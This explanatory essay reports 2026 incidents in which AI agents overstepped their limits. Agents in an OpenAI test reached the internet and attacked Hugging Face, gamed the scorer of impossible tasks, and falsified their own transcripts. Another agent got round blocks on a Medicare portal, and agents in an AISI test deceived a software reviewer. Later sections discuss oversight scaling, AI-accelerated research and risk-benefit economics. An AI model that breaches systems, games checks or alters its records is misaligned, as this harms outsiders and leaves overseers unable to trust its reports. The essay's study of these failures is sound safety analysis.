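The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent caused most of the trouble, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

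According to a technical report by OpenAI, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private collections of code and some internal data.

OpenAI let two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent coordinated others by sending them hundreds of assignments, which they often divided further. The agents had no lasting shared memory,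 so their messages served as one.

Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents began looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad account is probably right, since it also rests on the tested agents' own messages, but the exact counts are less certain.

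People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. Agents began leaving one another messages in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the same kind of activity, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, then resumed the cybersecurity tests two days later. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company blamed a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as much as a failure of security.

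Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to Hugging Face login credentials that agents had taken, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and that this was how OpenAI learned who the attacker was.

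### The Medicare portal

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed past activity and found an earlier case. On 18 June, US time, an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent got round the blocks. It accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patients' records.

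Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how slowly the government was informed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

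At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Nobody interrupted the agent, and the harm was small because the portal held little sensitive information.

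### A British test with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own incident in the same month while comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to test models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

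Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos runs (21%), 1 of 35 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. These percentages are not reliable estimates of the models' normal rates of misconduct. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and none told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

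A test like this can show that a kind of behaviour is possible, since one clear case is enough, but not how often the same model would do it for an ordinary customer with its filters on. The test is somewhat relevant to what happens inside AI companies, where staff also run models without the public safeguards, as OpenAI did in July.

AISI isn't sure whether the agents thought the people they dealt with were real or part of the exercise. If an agent thought everyone was fictional, its attempts at deception are weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test. But the messages reached real people either way, so this doesn't weaken the attempts as evidence about containment.

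### How quickly people reacted

| Incident | Time to notice | Time to stop it | Time to tell those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 9 days from the start of the attack for OpenAI to trace it, on 20 July; Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July | The attack had died down by the end of 13 July; OpenAI stopped the tests once it investigated the alert of 19 July, and the main model on 25 July | The day OpenAI traced it; the public heard on 21 July |
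| Medicare portal, 18 June | Up to 8 weeks; OpenAI had a record of it by 12 August | Nobody stopped the agent; the portal went offline after 88 days | 83 days |
| AISI test, 25–28 July | Up to 3 days, through an alert on 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | Within a week of the alert |

AISI's week ends on 4 August, the date of its announcement according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), but AISI had told the affected software platform earlier. In all three cases, noticing what the agents were doing took the most time. Once people at AISI knew, they needed only an hour to stop the agents. OpenAI had both the alert and the means to stop its agents in June, but the people who saw the warning signs didn't understand them.

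### Did control hold?

There is a good case that human control held, because people eventually stopped the agents and corrected what had gone wrong. OpenAI's staff cut off the agents' access and shut down the model responsible. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that by 18 August the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October without internet access, after teams of agents had tried to break the new defences and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. The company also dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, at least for a while, because of safety concerns.

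Detection has improved too. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models as they work during training. When an agent got into a New South Wales state system in the autumn, OpenAI told the government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The Medicare notification had taken 83 days.

The other reading is that people regained control because the agents were still limited. The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. To work out what had happened, the investigators relied on long records of the agents' reasoning and messages, which the agents had left on OpenAI's computers. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

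The most worrying finding is that some agents falsified the records of their own actions. METR found that agents had researched how to alter their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, which they wrongly assumed would read the transcripts. A more skilful system trying to fool its supervisors could use the same ability to remove the evidence people need. In a later pilot review, METR and Redwood found another weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its public safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

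The second reading explains more of what happened, particularly the long delays, but it doesn't imply that the next model will escape. The agents in July ran without protections that OpenAI uses for its products, and the company says those protections would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI has the most to gain from it. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the METR investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

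People regained control of the Morris worm and Boeing's MCAS, but those cases don't show whether this was because the systems lacked breadth or because they lacked wider goals. The July 2026 case also helps with this question. The agents had considerable breadth. They worked out how their test might be scored, which records might expose them and what other agents could contribute. Yet OpenAI's account of its response mentions no attempt by the agents to keep themselves running. This is some evidence that people can recover control of systems that have breadth but no wider goals, though it is one case, and the agents may not have known that anyone was about to shut them down.

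### Overreach or aims of their own?

Nearly all the evidence from 2026 is of overreach, in which an agent breaks rules to finish an assigned task, rather than of agents pursuing something nobody assigned. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to get a passing score, the one in Australia was looking for health statistics, and those at AISI were trying to solve their assigned challenge. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

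Overreach and independent aims need different remedies. Developers can reduce overreach by setting tasks that have solutions, stating what is out of bounds, and training models to stop and report when they are stuck. An agent with an aim of its own might treat all these measures as obstacles, and might behave well until it had a better opportunity to pursue that aim. Overreach also tends to end when the task does, as with LeCun's coffee robot.

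But agents can overreach even when they understand their task. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Nobody had told AISI's agents to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that they did so as a by-product of pursuing the task. This is close to what Omohundro and Russell predicted, since access, allies and a false identity are useful for many goals, including modest ones, and an attack can harm its victims even if the attacker only wants to pass a test.

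The simple account fits less well with METR's finding that some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments meant to produce information for the group. This could look like loyalty to a cause, but METR also found that some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had less to lose. At least one agent declined to join the attack because it judged the attack malicious, so the same training can evidently produce quite different conduct in the same situation.

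### When weaker models supervise stronger ones

Nobody could read everything these agents write. In the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was using AI models to help review about 50 petabytes of data for possible misconduct, on around 7,000 dedicated chips and at a cost of more than half a million US dollars a day. Human control over the strongest systems therefore depends partly on other AI systems, often weaker ones that people have more reason to trust.

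*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies how well a supervisor can oversee a stronger system as the gap in ability grows. It models oversight as a game between the two and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. Skill in a particular game rises with general ability, but only within a certain range. Below that range a model can't do the task at all, and above it extra ability stops helping.

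One hope is to supervise AI systems in steps, with a trusted model supervising a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. When the supervised system was 400 points stronger in general ability, the estimated chance of successful supervision was 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a war game. In chess, a player rated 400 points lower than their opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games. The chances fell further when the supervised systems were even stronger.

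The supervisor's chance of success fell as the gap widened, but it also varied more than fivefold with the type of game. Developers may be able to improve that chance considerably by making supervision more like the debate than the war game. These estimates come from curves fitted to games, though, and real supervisors have advantages the games leave out, such as owning the computers.

Real supervisors may also get more than one chance. If each forbidden action carried an independent 10% risk of discovery, an agent that took ten of them would be caught at least once with a probability of

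1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

This is a reason to expect that people will catch careless agents, as AISI did. It is less reassuring about an agent that needs to succeed only once or can tell when someone is watching.

### How much AI research AI already does

The gap between supervisors and the systems they supervise could widen faster if AI speeds up its own development. Most of the evidence on this comes from AI companies. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

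METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up rests largely on an index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up.

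Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its best internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People may well overestimate this, but even an accurate figure would be compatible with a much smaller overall gain. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

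1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/12)

If f is 55%, the result is about 2. The remaining 45% of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next, then takes about nine-tenths of the time.

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI would speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then, and that in August it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR examined that judgement separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

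People were still directing the research, and METR found that most of the acceleration came from staff using AI as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

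Other evidence suggests slower change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi is alarmed by METR's findings but concedes that, judging only by publicly released models, one could argue that progress jumped once in early 2026 without lastingly speeding up. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks AI could finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

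Naam's figures and METR's are more compatible than they appear. METR relied mostly on test scores to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while Naam looked at how long a job AI could complete inside other companies. A laboratory could double its pace by giving AI many short jobs while people still planned the long ones and corrected the mistakes. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't yet make the same comparison at the company where METR found the acceleration.

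## What benefits would general systems bring, and do they justify the risk to control?

The companies that use AI to speed up AI research expect the results to be extremely valuable. Russell, who has warned about the danger for years, agrees with them about the value. In *Human Compatible* he supposed that general-purpose AI would let everyone on Earth live about as well as a comfortable household in a rich country. World output would then rise roughly tenfold, from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion. He valued the extra income at a discount rate of 5%, which means that income a year from now counts for about 5% less than income today:

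($750 trillion − $76 trillion) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion

Russell's figure assumes that the increase arrives all at once, and it ignores the growth that would happen anyway. At 3% annual growth, the world economy would reach $750 trillion in 76 years. If AI raised growth to 10%, the economy would get there in 23 years, and arriving sooner would be worth about $4,700 trillion at the same discount rate. That is roughly a third of Russell's figure, but still about 60 years of world output at the time he wrote.

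Amodei puts more emphasis on medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he predicted that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thought this might eliminate most cancers, prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gives a personal reason for urgency, his father's death from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

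Faster thinking wouldn't speed up medicine by the same amount, though, because treatments must still be tested in people. Suppose a new drug takes five years of laboratory work and seven years of human trials. If AI cut the laboratory work to six months, the drug would still take seven and a half years. Amodei argued in 2024 that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so trials of a much better drug would show results sooner. The Covid-19 vaccines got through their trials in under a year, but they had exceptional funding, and infections were so widespread that it quickly became clear whether the vaccines worked. It might take decades to show that a treatment adds 50 years to people's lives.

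### How much growth to expect

Optimistic growth models are based on a feedback loop in which more output pays for more machines, the machines make discoveries, and the discoveries raise output. The loop breaks when research depends on people, because richer countries don't produce proportionally more of them. In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson concluded that AI could plausibly raise world growth to 30% a year this century, enough to double the economy in under three years.

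Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, expects very little by comparison. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) he estimated how much work AI would take over within ten years and how much money that would save. About 20% of tasks were open to AI, and companies could profitably automate about 23% of those, which makes 4.6% of all work. He put the average saving on that work at about 14%:

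0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity would therefore rise by about 0.7% over the whole decade, and national income by roughly 1%.

Davidson and Acemoglu have different machines in mind. Acemoglu's calculation covers AI that does existing tasks more cheaply. It leaves out machines that invent medicines or improve AI, which the optimists expect to produce most of the growth. His estimate is a good reason not to expect a boom from office chatbots, but we can't use it to determine what AGI would do.

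The measured gains are uneven. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed about 5,000 customer-support staff and found that an AI assistant helped them solve 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among beginners. In a METR experiment published the same year, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools were those of early 2025, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to be cautious about staff surveys.

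One of the clearest medical results from AI is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. In a 71-patient trial reported in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. The trial was too small and short to show lasting benefit.

Mathematics has moved faster. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, cites the result as a sign of how far OpenAI and Anthropic lead their rivals. But the speed of progress in mathematics is a poor guide to the speed of progress in medicine, because new treatments also have to be manufactured and tested on patients.

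### How much risk would faster growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger fast growth would be worth. He supposes that AI raises growth to a rate g but carries a probability δ of human extinction for each year that people use it.

He needs a price for a year of life. American valuations of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left imply roughly $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If v stands for this ratio, another year of AI-driven growth is worthwhile as long as

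δ × v < g

With growth of 10% and v = 6, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.7% a year. Jones tries risks of 1% and 2%, which he describes as completely made up. At 2%, people should stop at once. At 1%, they should continue only until v reaches 10, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer.

How soon that happens depends on how much people value extra wealth, which economists call its utility. One common assumption is logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, then

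v = 6 + ln c

and v reaches 10 when c = e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%. Under this assumption it would be right to accept a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards.

The other assumption is a risk aversion of 2, under which each further gain counts for much less. Then

v = 7c − 1

and v reaches 10 when c is only 1.57. That takes about 4.5 years, with a 96% chance of survival. With a risk aversion of 3, people should stop after 2.4 years.

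The answers differ so much because utility under the second assumption has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, life at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Losing everything would lower utility by 6, while infinite wealth would raise it by at most 1. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to prefer the more cautious result.

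Poorer people would accept more risk. If someone consumes half as much as the average American, the second formula gives v = 2.5 and an acceptable risk of 4% a year. For someone who consumes twice the average, v is 13 and the acceptable risk is below 0.8% a year. These figures assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, so they don't apply if most of the gains go to a few owners.

### Longer lives

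Jones also considers an AI that reduces deaths from disease and ageing. In this version the extinction risk comes once, when people switch the AI on. With a risk aversion of 2 and his other assumptions, the total value of the future is proportional to

W = 7 ÷ (0.01 + m) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + m + g)

where m is the share of people who die each year and g is the growth rate. The 0.01 makes later years count for less. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which the gamble has the same value as doing without AI, or 1 minus the ratio of the two values of W.

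| What AI changes | Growth | Deaths a year | W | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 1% | 325 | None |
| Faster growth only | 10% | 1% | 342 | 4.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | Infinite | 1% | 350 | 7.1% |
| Longer lives only | 2% | 0.5% | 438 | 26% |
| Faster growth and longer lives | 10% | 0.5% | 458 | 29% |

In the formula, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. That alone would justify a risk of about 26%, more than three times the risk that unlimited wealth would justify. Extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra money does, so the case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on medicine.

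Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI makes people richer but not longer-lived, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future generations count for more. If it also halves the death rate, Jones gets an acceptable risk above 90%, partly because the birth rate stays the same, so the population grows faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

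Jones notes that his method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many would consider extinction far worse because nobody would be left to recover. People who hold that view should accept less risk than the table suggests.

The calculation also treats the risk as fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the comparison with rolling dice because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much spending to lower the risk would be justified, starting from the same $10 million valuation of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's national income per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of national income a year. In most of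 the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of national income was justified even if he gave no weight to future generations, although the right amount depends on how well the spending works.

### When people lose control but survive

Jones's figures are for extinction, but people could lose control and live on. Suppose that life afterwards would be worth a fraction s of what it would have been. The test for another year of AI growth becomes

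δ × (1 − s) × v < g

where δ is now the yearly probability of losing control. At 2% a year, with v = 6, extinction would cost 12% and outweigh growth of 10%. If life under the machines were worth half as much as life now, the cost would be 6% and people should continue. If it were worse than death, s would be negative and the cost would be above 12%.

This adjustment makes AI look more acceptable, but it leaves out much of what people might mind. Jones values only consumption and years of life, so he would count no loss if people were rich and healthy but had no say in their own future. Carlsmith, who differs from Jones on whether control has value in itself, gave a 95% probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

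### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom, whose 2014 book spread the comparison with gorillas, now argues for accepting considerable risk to develop superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and certain death from heart disease, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure what kills most of them.

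He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. With an extinction risk of x, building superintelligence at once increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

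People don't have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but people keep dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the speed at which safety research reduces the risk. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the remaining risk falls to

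(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

With a starting risk of 50%, his formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | r | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | None | 50% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Long waits make sense only when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting improves safety too little, and if it is very fast, the research is finished before a long wait is needed. Bostrom also tries versions of the model in which later years count for less or people are more cautious. These changes mostly lengthen the waits, but seldom by decades.

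These examples use a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is too high for short waits. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The 2.5% figure is an average over the remaining lifetimes of people now alive, whose death rate will rise as they age. With a death rate of 0.8% and a risk that halves every year, the formula gives a best wait of between five and six years instead of 3.9, and the risk at launch is about 1%.

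Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after a system becomes capable enough to be called AGI, because researchers could then test the actual system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing there, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a system can do harm before anyone deploys it, as happened in July 2026, when agents from a test inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. Rivals may also make the pause impossible, and Bostrom himself says the leading developers are only a few months apart.

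He considers only the interests of people alive today. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he writes that he wouldn't argue this is the correct standpoint. Anyone who cares about later generations should accept much less risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a ten-year delay would affect them very little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

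The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides only about their own operation, but a few companies or governments would decide on superintelligence for eight billion people. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ, since someone old or very ill has more reason to hurry than a healthy child.

### Could narrower machines bring the same benefits?

These calculations compare AGI with a world in which medicine hardly improves. But AlphaFold helps researchers design drugs, and it has no goals of its own and doesn't act without approval. Bostrom agrees that if specialised AI slowed ageing first, it would make sense to wait much longer for AGI.

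Jones's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, as in the last row of the earlier table. If safer tools could achieve part of that reduction without it, the highest acceptable risk for going on to AGI would fall:

| Yearly death rate with tools alone | Highest acceptable risk for AGI |
|---|---|
| 1%, no improvement | 29% |
| 0.75%, half the improvement | 18% |
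| 0.5%, the whole improvement | 4% |

This assumes that the tools carry no extinction risk and work as soon as AGI would. If they took 30 years longer, many people alive today would die in the meantime, and the acceptable risk from AGI would be higher.

Aguirre thinks tools can provide most of what people want from AI. His "Tool AI" could be very capable but would never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. It could include a system that designs proteins far better than any chemist but does nothing else, or a general assistant that knows a little about everything but needs approval to act. People could connect several tools as long as they kept oversight of the whole.

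He proposes four kinds of rules to keep companies within these limits:

- Developers would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would cap both amounts, so that systems could not become too powerful or operate too quickly. Security features in the chips would help to enforce the caps.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless. More limited systems would have some legal protection.
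- Regulators would demand more proof of safety from more dangerous systems.

Aguirre thinks the caps on computing power are enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips. But programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and a low cap would also stop some harmless projects.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, proposes a different way to leave out autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. It would treat a sentence on the internet as evidence that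 somebody wrote it, not as something to believe or imitate. Such a system could suggest explanations for a disease. It could also estimate the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, would divide the abilities of a superintelligence among separate services. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes services with a limited task, budget and time. To build a bridge, one service could propose designs, a second could look for ways they might collapse and a third could estimate the cost. People would then choose a design. Such services could also improve AI itself, so rapid progress would not require a single agent with long-term aims.

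All three proposals face the objection that tools may be less useful. Amodei's compressed century of medicine relies on millions of AI systems that run projects for days or weeks without help. If a person had to approve each experiment, research could go no faster than that person could approve them. The delay would be a serious loss for AI research and for managing a large company. It would matter less for drugs, because trials in patients would still take years.

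The competitive pressure that Ngo and Carlsmith describe would also work against companies that voluntarily built only tools. That is a reason to prefer Aguirre's legal limits to voluntary ones, but the same pressure would lead companies and governments to resist legal limits.

Tools are also easy to convert into agents. A programmer can ask a question-answering system which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer automatically, report the result and ask again. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, hobbyists did this with a free program called AutoGPT. It worked poorly, mainly because the underlying model made too many mistakes, and a better Scientist AI would make fewer. Drexler's services could form an agent in the same way, like Carlsmith's three programs that together replace a chief executive. So tools would reduce the risk of a system accidentally acting on its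 own, but people would still have to prevent anyone from giving a tool a goal and letting it pursue that goal freely.

### How fast to go

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio were among the first to sign. The statement allows all AI short of superintelligence, but doesn't specify how to recognise that boundary or enforce the ban.

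In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the speed of AI development, and in September Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown agents going beyond their task. He thought similar agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

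Amodei would let training continue, but he wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He believes even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research.

That claim looks modest by Bostrom's standards. At a catastrophe risk of 10% and today's death rate of 0.8%, a year's delay would increase life expectancy if it cut the risk to about 9.3%. With Bostrom's higher death rate, it would have to cut the risk to about 7.8%. So even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a short delay if the safety research reduces the risk enough.

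The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's essay. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was less convinced that the whole industry needed to slow down. US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance. Amodei gave it some reason for suspicion, because he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions might preserve the American lead that makes a slowdown possible, but they also make China less likely to join one.

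Trump's remark rests on the assumption that the country that builds the most powerful AI will control it. If Aguirre is right that such systems absorb power, a country could build one first and still lose control of it. But Trump's fear of falling behind would be reasonable if the systems stayed obedient, since a rival government could then use them against the United States.

In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei described a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles Amodei proposes for new laws. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will go well if everyone does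 their job.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants to go further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how fast safety research can reduce the risk. If it could cut the risk by 90% a year, a delay of a year or two might be enough, but at 10% a year even Bostrom's formula can give a delay of most of a decade.

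A badly designed pause could also make matters worse. Bostrom warns that AI work might move to military projects or less careful countries, and that faster chips could pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capability when it ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and discredit later ones, and a strict one might need oppressive enforcement or become permanent. He thinks a leading company could avoid many of these problems by pausing to use its head start for safety work, because the pause would end when a rival caught up, though this would also keep it short.

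### Whose control?

Even if humans keep control of AI, most people could still end up with very little. A perfectly obedient system might obey the head of one company or government. Aguirre notes that the concentration of power would remain a danger even if engineers made AI do what its owners want.

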